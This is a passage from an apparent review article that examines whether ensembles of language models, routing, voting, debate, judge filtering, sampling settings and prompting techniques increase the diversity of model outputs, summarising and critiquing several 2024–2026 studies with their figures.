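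One reason is that the models wrote their ideas in batches of 100 and could take earlier ideas into account. When GPT-4o wrote each idea in a separate session, its diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452, a drop about eight times as large as the gain from mixing four companies' models. Terwiesch and colleagues did not test a mix of models with each idea written in a separate session, where an ensemble would have had more room to help.

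Style may account for part of the mix's small lead over GPT-4 Turbo. In another test, the researchers had a model rewrite the students' and GPT-4's ideas in the same style, which narrowed the gap in diversity between them by 10% to 20%. They did not rewrite the mixed set, so any differences in how the four models write still count towards its score. All the models in the mix are also several generations old.

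### Everyday requests and diversity coverage

Embedding distance gives no credit for good answers. Liu and colleagues therefore combine variety and quality in a measure called diversity coverage. Suppose a model or an ensemble gives B answers to a prompt. Software removes the repeats and scores the quality of the remaining answers from 1 to 10, as in NoveltyBench. Then:

diversity coverage = sum of the distinct answers' quality scores ÷ highest possible sum

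The highest possible sum is 10 × B, which is 500 for the 50 answers the researchers usually collected. A set with 40 distinct answers of average quality 3 has a coverage of 120 ÷ 500, or 24%. Despite its name, coverage is not the share of all valid answers that the set contains, because nobody can list every valid answer to an open-ended request.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. They asked each model to list every answer it could, and repeated the request until they had 50 answers. The prompts were NoveltyBench's 1,000 real user requests (NB-WildChat) and 92 of the 100 prompts its team wrote (NB-Curated).

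In a pilot study, the researchers chose the models after seeing how well each one had done on the same prompts:

| Source of the 50 answers | NB-WildChat | NB-Curated |
|---|---|---|
| A random model for each prompt | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| The best model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| The two best models overall, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| The best model for each prompt | 33.0% | 59.6% |

On the user requests, pooling the two best models, both OLMo models, raised coverage by 1.8 percentage points over the best single model. On the curated prompts, the two best were Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and pooling them lowered coverage by 1.4 points. These results give no sign that mixing developers helped.

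Users normally have to choose models before they know the results. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues used 700 of the user requests to choose the models and 200 others to test them. Pooling the two best models gave 23.8% coverage, the same as the best single model, so the gain from the pilot disappeared.

They also tried larger ensembles on ten of the user requests, always with 50 answers in total. In one version they added models in order of individual score, and in the other at random.

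| Models sharing the 50 answers | Best models first | Random models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 25.4% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 27.2% | 24.3% |
| 18 | 22.5% | 24.3% |

The bottom row uses all 18 models in both columns, yet the two figures differ by 1.8 points, so differences of that size mean little with only ten prompts. The general pattern still fits the theory. Adding models helps a user who starts with a random model but not one who starts with the best model.

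Even the gain in the right-hand column comes mostly from better answers rather than more distinct ones. The number of distinct answers was 35.9 with one random model, 39.1 with five and 36.6 with all 18. It probably fell after five because 18 models sharing 50 places contribute only two or three answers each. Liu and colleagues found that answers at the start of a model's list tend to be better than later ones. These early answers may also be more obvious, which would make different models' lists begin similarly.

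Letting a model list its answers matters as much here as it did for the product ideas. On the 200 test requests, a model picked at random gave an average of 27.8 distinct answers out of 50 when it could list them, but 13.7 when it had to give one at a time. The best single model, an OLMo with 1 billion parameters, reached 42.6. The one-word census implies a ceiling of two to four distinct answers from ten models, but these results show that the ceiling applies to short answers that models give separately, not to every way of asking.

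### Choosing a model for each question

The largest figure in the pilot study, 33.0%, comes from switching models between prompts rather than pooling their answers, since a single model supplies all 50 answers to each prompt. It overstates what users could achieve, because the researchers chose the best model for each prompt using the same answers that they then reported. Some of the 18 models will have been chosen partly by luck.

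To find out how much of this gain is available in advance, Liu and colleagues trained a router, a set of small classifiers that predict from the prompt which model will do best. These are the results on the 200 test requests:

| Source of the 50 answers | Distinct answers | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on the training requests | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Two best models, 25 answers each | 39.1 | 3.4 | 23.8% |
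| Router, one model per prompt | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Router, two models per prompt | 38.4 | 3.8 | 26.7% |
| Best model per prompt, with hindsight | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |
| Best pair per prompt, with hindsight | 40.7 | 4.5 | 35.8% |

The router raised coverage by 2.5 points, about a quarter of the difference between the best single model and the hindsight figure. The gain came from better answers, since the number of distinct answers fell from 42.6 to 38.1. The small OLMo model would have been a better choice for someone who only wanted as many different answers as possible.

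Letting the router pick two models instead of one added just 0.4 points on these requests, but it helped more on the curated prompts, which the router had not seen in training. The one-model router's 39.3% on those prompts was not significantly better than the best single model's 38.6%, but the two-model router reached 42.2%. Pooling may be more useful on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the router's first choice is less reliable. The single-model figure is much lower than the pilot study's 47.0% because this time the researchers had to choose the model by its results on user requests.

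The same approach might work with commercial models. Liu and colleagues gave the test requests to five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and again found that no model was best on every prompt, but they did not pool or route these models. Each model's coverage was between 18.8% and 21.5%, below the small OLMo model's 23.8%, because each gave only 24 to 28 distinct answers out of 50.

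*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* applies routing to research ideas. Staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York wrote 155 questions in six fields, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. A model proposes one idea at a time and can see its earlier ideas. The run ends when an idea is too close to an earlier one or does not answer the question coherently, and the score is the number of ideas up to that point. Software and a judge model, o1-mini, make these decisions. The standards are low, since an idea needs only 15 out of 100 for coherence, so the score mostly measures how long a model can go without repeating itself, not how good the science is.

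Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on did best of the 30 model versions tested, averaging about 35 ideas per question. A router that sent each field's questions to the highest-scoring model in that field did at least as well as Claude in every field. That result was almost certain in advance, because the researchers had picked each field's best model by its scores on the same questions. A fair test would need new questions, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

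### Models that add to a shared list

The Brookhaven researchers also built ensembles in which several models contribute to one list of ideas. In one version, Top-5, software picks one of the five highest-scoring models at each step, favouring the better ones, and that model adds an idea after seeing the whole list. Unlike in a debate, the models do not criticise one another's ideas. Top-5 produced longer lists than any single model, even when the weaker members got more turns than the stronger ones.

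This is better evidence for variety than it may seem, because the scoring rule penalizes mixed groups. Suppose a model has the same chance, f, of ending the run at every step. It will give (1 − f)/f ideas on average, so f is 1/36 for a model that averages 35 ideas and 1/11 for one that averages 10. If software picks between the two at random at each step and neither benefits from the other's presence, f averages 0.059 and the pair produces only about 16 ideas, well below 22.5, the midpoint of the two models' scores.

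Top-5 could beat its best member only if mixing made the models less likely to fail. Models with different ideas would be expected to have this effect, because each model uses up the ideas it produces most readily more slowly when other models write most of the list. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain, since Top-5 generates only one idea per step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more reasoning per idea than any other model in the researchers' comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI models. However, the researchers chose the five members by their scores on the same questions, which may have exaggerated the gain.

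Another ensemble, made up of five models from five different companies, scored below the best single model. The researchers conclude that variety is not enough unless the members are also capable. However, the scoring rule alone could have caused this result, because one weak model can end a run even after contributing good ideas to it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether mixing models from different companies adds ideas.

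Top-5-Parallel scored highest, but its design makes it impossible to tell whether the gain came from using different models or from the extra computation. At each step, all five models write a candidate idea, and another copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet adds the most promising one to the list. A single model would probably also do better if it wrote five drafts and a selector chose among them. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of failing and the selector always avoided the failures, a step would fail only once in 100,000 times.

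The study's results show that extra computation can have a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from about 18 to between 31 and 35 when allowed to reason before answering. Isolating the effect of variety would have required a control in which the best single model wrote all five drafts and the same selector chose among them.

### How many model ideas match people's

An ensemble's members can also make up for repetition by producing far more answers than people would. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with one model, GPT-4o. They measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest idea in a growing pool of the model's ideas. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. For the student idea hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

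Another of the study's measurements allows a rough estimate of how many ideas the model would need to match the coverage of the students' ideas, a number the study doesn't report. In the shortest network that links all the student ideas, the average link length is 0.481. An idea's nearest neighbour can't be further away than any idea it is linked to, so student ideas are on average no more than about 0.481 from the closest other student idea. GPT-4o needed nearly 1,000 ideas to get that close. Matching the coverage of 200 student ideas would therefore take about 1,000 GPT-4o ideas, and possibly many more.

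*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* found an even less favourable ratio for alternative uses of everyday objects. One small model, Ministral 8B, covered 62% of the range of human answers with 2,000 answers, about the same as other people covered with 200 (63%). With 2,000 answers, people covered 89%. In the test that asks for unrelated nouns, 250 responses from Qwen2.5 7B covered 63%, while only 50 human responses covered 70%.

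These ratios apply to single models, and a mix of models might need fewer answers. Model answers also cost so little that generating five or ten times as many is often acceptable, but someone still has to read them or use a method that selects the unusual ones.

The ideas that models miss are not necessarily valuable. Terwiesch and colleagues had college-age Americans rate how likely they would be to buy each product. Student ideas further from any of GPT-4's ideas got lower ratings, by about 3 percentage points for each extra 0.1 of distance. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, although it supplied only half of the 400 compared. A company looking for one good product may therefore lose little from the model's narrower range. The loss is more serious in a uniqueness task, because competitors with the same model will find the same popular ideas.

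### Gains with an equal number of answers

Three of the four studies compare an ensemble with a single model that gives the same number of answers. In the table, "typical model" means the average over single models. The rows for Liu and colleagues use the two best models as the ensemble.

| Task and measure | Answers per set | Typical model | Best model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy cases, Vendi Score | 16 | 1.43 | not reported | 1.69 |
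| Product ideas, embedding distance | 100 | 0.736 | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| User requests in the pilot, coverage | 50 | 18.1% | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| User requests in the test set, coverage | 50 | 18.1% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Curated prompts in the pilot, coverage | 50 | 37.5% | 47.0% | 45.6% |

The ensemble beat the typical model every time, but its results against the best model ranged from a small gain to a small loss. Vega-Barbas and colleagues compared their ensemble only with the average single model, so the most varied of the sixteen models might have matched it.

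The scientific ensembles don't fit this format, because their score is the number of answers. Top-5 keeps the number of drafts per idea constant and still beats its best member, which makes it the strongest result in favour of mixing models. Its members could also see one another's ideas, unlike the models in the table's ensembles.

Liu and colleagues' router took two to three times as long as the best single model to produce 50 answers, mainly because it often chose larger models. In the same time, the small OLMo model could have produced 100 answers or more. None of the studies compared an ensemble with a single model given equal time.

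## What is lost when outputs are selected, merged or debated

In most of the experiments above, every distinct answer the models gave counted towards the result. Many ensembles instead return one answer or a short list, so an unusual answer that a model produces can still be dropped in a later step.

### Voting and choosing by similarity

Voting returns the most common answer and drops the rest. Suppose each model independently outputs "oak" 70% of the time, "maple" 20% and "baobab" 10%, and the voting software breaks ties at random.

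| Models voting | Oak wins | Maple wins | Baobab wins | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 95% | 4% | 0.6% | 1.2 |

A larger ensemble collects more distinct trees but returns a less varied output, because each extra vote makes the most probable tree more likely to win. Over repeated runs, voting has much the same effect as lowering the temperature.

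Majority voting helps on single-answer tasks when the most common answer is right, but it loses correct minority answers there too. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right. But the majority vote beat the best member in 10% of groups, or 19% when Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote.

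Long answers such as programs and stories rarely match word for word, so software can't count votes, but it can favour the answers that most resemble the others. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2026) tested this on 525 bugs from real Java projects. Ten small coding models each wrote ten repairs per bug, and software kept ten of the hundred. A bug counted as fixed if at least one of those ten passed the project's tests.

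| Repairs kept for each bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| The ten most similar to the rest | 25 |
| The first one from each model | 97 |
| The ten least similar to the rest | 129 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 164 |
| All hundred | 205 |

The best single model fixed 112 bugs with its own ten repairs, so choosing by similarity lost far more fixes than the ensemble had added. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap and attribute it to models making the same mistakes. Redundancy probably contributes too, because the ten most similar repairs are likely to be near copies that usually fail together.

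Choosing outputs for their differences isn't always better than following a simple rule. On a set of programming-contest problems, keeping the first answer from each model solved 169, while the method that fixed 164 bugs solved 160. Programmers can also run tests to discard the bad candidates in a varied shortlist, but there are no such tests for metaphors.

### Merging answers into one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known merging method, mixture-of-agents, which arranges models in layers. Several models answer a prompt, and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares responses with reference answers, the method scored 65.1% using only open models, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

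Whether merging keeps a rare answer depends on the request. If the user wants a list of treatment options, the merging model can include every option in the responses it receives. If the user wants one metaphor for time, the model has to choose one or blend several. When eight responses compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, the model is unlikely to choose the thief. AlpacaEval can't detect such losses because it scores one response at a time. One advantage of merging over voting is that the final model can write something that none of the earlier models produced.

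### Models that discuss an idea

Debate lets models copy one another before they have finished answering. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined this at three levels: the underlying model, the roles it plays, and the size and structure of the group. In the basic set-up, three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, discuss a machine learning topic over several rounds before one of them writes a research proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and calculated the Vendi Score of the resulting proposals. Since each discussion produces one proposal, the score measures how much the outcomes of repeated discussions differ, but does not directly measure how many ideas came up along the way.

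The prompts gave the agents different roles. The second column of figures below comes partly from differences that the paper's appendices report.

| Group | Vendi Score, all topics together | Average within one topic |
|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| Senior researchers with no special roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 |
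| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety. They emphasise the students' 74% lead over the experts (8.08 against 4.65), but those scores include differences between topics. For someone who wants ideas on a single topic, the last column is more relevant, and there the students' lead is 25%.

The transcripts do show agents following one another. In about 61% of discussions with a leader, collaborators opened their turns with phrases such as "Building on", and in fewer than 1% they opened by disagreeing. Collaborators also stayed closer to the leader's opening remarks (a cosine similarity of 0.63) than students did to their first speaker's (0.44). In neuroscience, the experts repeatedly proposed multi-scale models of how connections between neurons change.

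The evidence that a leader makes the final proposals less varied is weaker. Groups with a leader came second of the five when all topics were pooled. The appendices give two conflicting scores, 1.66 and 3.09, and whether groups with a leader did worse than senior researchers with no special roles depends on which is right. Seniority alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since when agents talked as equals, those labelled senior scored slightly higher than those labelled junior, 3.02 against 2.89.

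The study reports that stronger and more heavily aligned models give less varied proposals. Its main figure is that GPT-5.1 scored 1.66, 46% below DeepSeek-V3's 3.09. But GPT-5.1 was playing experts from different fields, and another appendix gives 3.09 as DeepSeek's score when playing senior researchers. DeepSeek scored 2.20 when playing experts, which narrows the gap to 24%. When both models played students, their scores did not differ significantly (2.87 for GPT-5.1 and 2.76 for DeepSeek).

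Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi Score rose slightly, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, while the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Every group wrote one proposal per discussion, whatever its size, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents. If the score had stayed at 3.09, the score per agent would still have fallen to 0.44. Larger groups therefore added little diversity here, but the fall in the score per agent is not a sign of collapse.

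The results for communication structure are also less clear than the abstract of *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (ICML 2026) suggests. The abstract stresses preserving independence and disagreement. The nominal group technique, in which members write down their ideas alone before they talk, is one way to do that, and with GPT-5.1 it raised the score from 1.66 in the default discussion to 2.53. But a third format, in which all the agents saw the whole conversation from the start, scored 2.82. This format also beat the nominal group technique when DeepSeek agents played senior researchers, 3.13 to 2.67, and the two were about equal when agents played students. One round of independent writing can't guarantee varied results if the later discussion and the final write-up make the ideas similar again.

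Differences of this size may partly reflect when the researchers ran each condition. Discussions with a leader scored 2.79 at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 but only 2.29 at 0.7. Temperature alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. The runs at 0.7 came from an earlier batch, so something else may have changed between batches.

When three different models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) played the three students, the average score rose from 2.76 to 3.40, with gains on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing models did not raise the students' score but raised the experts' from 2.20 to 2.94. Without scores for groups made up entirely of GPT-4o or Claude, it's unclear whether the mixture helped or one of the added models gives more varied output on its own.

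### Filtering by a judge

An ensemble can also have a model score every answer and keep the best. The result then depends on how well its scores match the preferences of the people who will use the answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The scores matched average human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

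Part of that drop would occur even if the judge were no less accurate, because correlations shrink when the things being compared differ less. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings over a wide range of responses. If someone selects responses whose ratings are only half as spread out, and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35. The same effect may lower the correlation for contested responses, since their average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale.

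Once a filter has removed the bad answers, the judge has to choose among good ones, and its scores for these are a poor guide to what people like. Random errors in the scores would do little harm to variety, because different kinds of answer would be selected on different occasions. A consistent bias would reduce variety by favouring the same kinds every time. If the judge shared the preference for familiar text that may affect preference training, it would remove the answers that the extra models had added. Jiang and colleagues did not test which kinds of answer the judges favoured, so the size of this effect is unknown.

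A judge that predicted average ratings perfectly could still discard an output that many readers prefer. Suppose half the readers give a poem five out of five and the other half give it one, while everybody gives a second poem four. The averages are three and four, so the judge keeps the second poem and discards the one that half the readers liked best. Filtering by average rating is safer for removing failures than for picking a winner.

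### The all-wrong rate

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turns the fact that a selector can only return what is in the pool into a limit for tasks with checkable answers. (This is Josef Chen, not Nuo Chen of the multi-agent study.) If β is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model fails, then for any vote, router or other method that returns one of the models' answers:

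accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had answered, so β was 5.2%. The best single model got 83.6% right, so perfect selection among the models' answers could raise accuracy by at most 11.2 percentage points, to 94.8%. The estimate of β is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Errors in the answer key or the grading could also make it appear that every model failed a problem.

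People who build ensembles often look at the average correlation between two models' errors, the quantity behind the earlier formula for effective votes. It can't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions:

| Question | Models that fail in the first case | Models that fail in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
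| 4 | C | A and B |

In both cases each model fails on two questions, and each pair of models fails together on exactly one. The pairwise correlations are therefore the same, but the all-wrong rate is 25% in the first case and zero in the second.

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would be wrong on 2.1% of problems. The real rate was about 2.5 times as high, and the gap grew with the number of models. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model gets wrong, which comparisons of two models at a time can't capture.

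The format of a question also affects whether any model answers it correctly. On 79 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model always found the right option. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since with enough models some will pick the right option by luck.

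Real selectors also fall well short of the limit. On an easier mix of tests with 15 models, a trained router raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%, about 9% of the possible gain. A language model asked to do the routing sent every question to the best single model.

Chen leaves open whether the findings extend to generative tasks without checkable answers. The 5.2% all-wrong rate can't be carried over to creative work. When any tree is an acceptable answer, the models are almost never all wrong, however few different trees they name. The reasoning still applies if an answer counts as wrong when an opponent has already used it. In the earlier example with a shared runner-up, each model gives one of the two common answers 96.9% of the time, so all ten do with probability 0.969¹⁰, or 73%. If opponents have already used both answers, even a perfect selector can score at most 27% of the time.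 Merging and debate could in principle exceed 27%, because they can produce answers that were not in the pool.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

If weak members lower the quality of the answers, an ensemble might do better with several samples from its best model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this Self-MoA in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Six answers from WizardLM-2, merged by another model, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for merging one answer from each of six different models.

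Of the six models, WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% alone and the others scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so mixing meant replacing five good drafts with worse ones. Li and colleagues also ran more than 200 experiments on general knowledge, code and mathematics. Both the quality and the diversity of the drafts were associated with better results, but quality mattered more.

To give mixing a better chance, they then used three models that each excelled at one of those subjects. Self-MoA, using the best model for each subject, still beat all 13 mixtures on all three. Much of that advantage came from knowing which model to use. On code, the specialist scored 49.5% alone and 50.8% with Self-MoA, compared with 47.0% for the best mixture. When they combined the subjects into one test, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

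Chen's results suggest that mixing models helps when they are similarly accurate. Across all 455 groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. Chen then compared six models of similar accuracy with repeated samples from the best of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples. When each side used three answers, the mixture was on average 2.7 points more accurate, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

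These findings are compatible. Mixing helps when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes, and it hurts when it replaces a strong model's answers with a weak one's. But both groups measured accuracy or a judge's preference, not the number of distinct answers, so Self-MoA's success isn't evidence that resampling one model gives a wider choice of ideas.

Forecasting shows how much a different member can be worth. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) averaged probability forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. For squared error, the benefit of averaging is exact:

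error of the average = average error of the members − spread of their forecasts

Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. If both models had forecast 0.7, averaging would not have reduced the error.

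Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. They scored the teams on a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third best alone, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower. The best team without the fine-tuned model scored about 0.6 points lower. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because those two models' forecasts were so alike.

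The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. Grok 4 improved the average forecast by shifting it, but the user sees only the resulting probability, whereas someone collecting ideas would need to see the dissenting answer itself.

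## Ways to get more distinct answers

Better selection can keep rare answers from being thrown away, but getting answers that no model gave requires changing what the models write. Users can try to do this by changing the prompt or, where the provider still allows it, the sampling settings. Developers can also do it in training.

### Sampling settings

A higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities, which makes both rare valid answers and rare mistakes more likely. Suppose a model gives "oak" a probability of 0.949 and ten other trees 0.005 each, and spreads the last 0.001 evenly over a thousand tokens that aren't trees. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. The combined probability of the ten other trees rises from 0.05 to about 0.26, while that of the tokens that aren't trees rises from 0.001 to about 0.37. Min-p,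 which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, can then remove the tokens that aren't trees.

| Share of replies | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 | Temperature 2, min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 94.9% | 36.3% | 100% | 57.9% |
| Ten other trees | 5.0% | 26.4% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Not trees | 0.1% | 37.3% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the thousand wrong tokens is very unlikely, but together they make up over a third of replies at the higher temperature. This is probably also why Wenger and Kenett's models produced gibberish at high temperatures. Min-p removes these wrong tokens, but with the fraction set to 0.1, the value Jiang and colleagues used, it also removes all ten of the other trees, and the model names only oaks again. Min-p can therefore cancel the benefit of a high temperature on prompts where a model strongly favours one answer.

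According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier reanalysis that found no benefit from min-p also showed that min-p's inventors had omitted a third of the collected scores from their first human evaluation.

Users of many current models can no longer change the sampling settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k (a setting that keeps only the k most likely tokens). Google tells developers moving to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models to delete these settings from their requests. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, which leaves users almost no control. The documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many providers, includes an error message for any non-default value on Fable 5.1. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*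 lists the same settings as ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. Many models also ignored the temperature setting in Parikh's census, which used OpenRouter.

OpenAI's models are less uniform in the sampling settings they accept. In the developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message to show that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists no sampling settings for most reasoning models, but does list them for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

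Turning reasoning off made answers less conventional in the census, but that option is disappearing too. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that both models reject requests to disable reasoning. People who run open-weight models, whose files are public, on their own computers can still change every setting, but everyone else has to rely mainly on the prompt.

### Asking for something original

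Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]". The first only added the word "creative". The second asked for something original and memorable without clichés, and the third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Fifteen models answered each version 50 times for each of twelve topics.

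All five made the embeddings more diverse. To check whether the metaphors also contained more ideas, the researchers had a language model assign each one to a core idea. The right-hand column gives the range for the strongest rewordings.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, as a share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% to 35% |
| Most common idea, as a share of all answers | 39% | 18% to 20% |
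| Answers that fitted no idea | 20% | 39% to 45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97 to 3.99 |

The favourite idea clearly became less common, though by less than the second row suggests, because every answer the labelling model couldn't classify lowers that share. The small rise in the effective number of ideas was far from statistically significant. Some of the unclassifiable metaphors may have contained new ideas and others may have been obscure, but it's hard to say which because nobody rated their quality. The safest reading is that these prompts shift probability from the favourite to images the models already used occasionally.

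Models given the same instruction to be unusual may also agree on what counts as unusual. Parikh asked 44 models for a fruit and got four different ones. When asked for "an unusual fruit", the same models named twelve different fruits, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The three most common fruits made up 84% of the answers.

Asking for an "unusual" fruit still produces more variety. Ten answers drawn at random from the "unusual" pool would contain up to 3.9 different fruits on average. Ten answers to the ordinary request would contain about 2.1, if apples and mangoes were as common among these 44 models as in the full census. In a task that rewards unique answers, however, durian is now a poor answer, because any opponent who thought of the same instruction will probably have it too.

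### Several answers in one response

Asking a model for a list can produce more distinct answers, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. The models Liu and colleagues tested gave about twice as many distinct answers in a list as they did one at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect with metaphors for time. When they included the replies that offered a list and counted every comparison in them, the effective number of comparisons rose from 1.86 to 6.23. Most of the models rarely offered a list unprompted, so a user who wants one has to ask.

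In Verbalized Sampling, the method named in the title of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper on typicality bias, the user asks for, say, five answers to a prompt and the probability of each. The model writes the answers and probabilities as text. Software then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities, or the user keeps all five. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%, to push the model towards rarer ones.

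The argument for requesting a set of answers with probabilities is that preference training pushes a model towards the most typical response to a request. If asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke, but the typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set, which may come closer to the range that the base model learned from its training text.

A model that names an oak 95% of the time might write a list giving oak a probability of 0.4, maple 0.2, pine and birch 0.15 each, and baobab 0.1. Two draws from that list would match about 26% of the time, compared with at least 90% for two direct answers. The stated numbers are generated text, so they needn't match the model's actual probabilities. A mismatch hardly matters for collecting ideas, as long as the list is varied.

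Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. More capable models gained more, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

If several models, or several separate conversations with one model, each write a list, the lists may all begin with the same items. Asking ten models for five trees each could produce the same five trees ten times.

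### Planning directions first

One solution is to assign each request a broad direction in advance. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, had a model propose five directions for a creative task in a single planning step. They then ran 150 separate requests in parallel, 30 for each direction. The tasks were short stories, slogans, and alternative uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a tyre.

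Another method added one sentence telling the model to make its response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. A third method, which took more computation, first generated 150 answers. It then repeated each request with three of those answers included, one of them the request's own first attempt, and asked for something different. The table gives the increase in average embedding distance over plain, independent requests.

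| Model | "Stand out" sentence alone | Planned directions with the sentence | Best method that shows other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Adding the "stand out" sentence increased the number of tokens by only about 10%. For GPT-5.4, planned directions with the sentence used 1.6 times as many tokens as plain requests, and rewriting after seeing three answers used 3.7 times as many. Quality did not seem to drop. The sentence raised the automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, and planned directions with the sentence also scored above plain requests. But no people rated the answers, and the slogan score mostly measured whether phrases were reused.

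Ibrahim and colleagues also sorted all the answers to each prompt into regions of similar meaning. With planned directions, the first seven or eight answers were spread over these regions as evenly as all 150 plain answers. With the "stand out" sentence alone, it took about 18 answers to match that spread.

Another version showed every request the same three earlier answers and told the model to avoid them. It needed about 24. This looks like the durian problem again, since a shared list of things to avoid offers no alternatives, and the models may all choose the next most obvious answer. A plan gives different requests different directions. It does less to separate the 30 answers that share a direction, and the methods that showed each request its own few examples were better at preventing near-copies.

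### Personas

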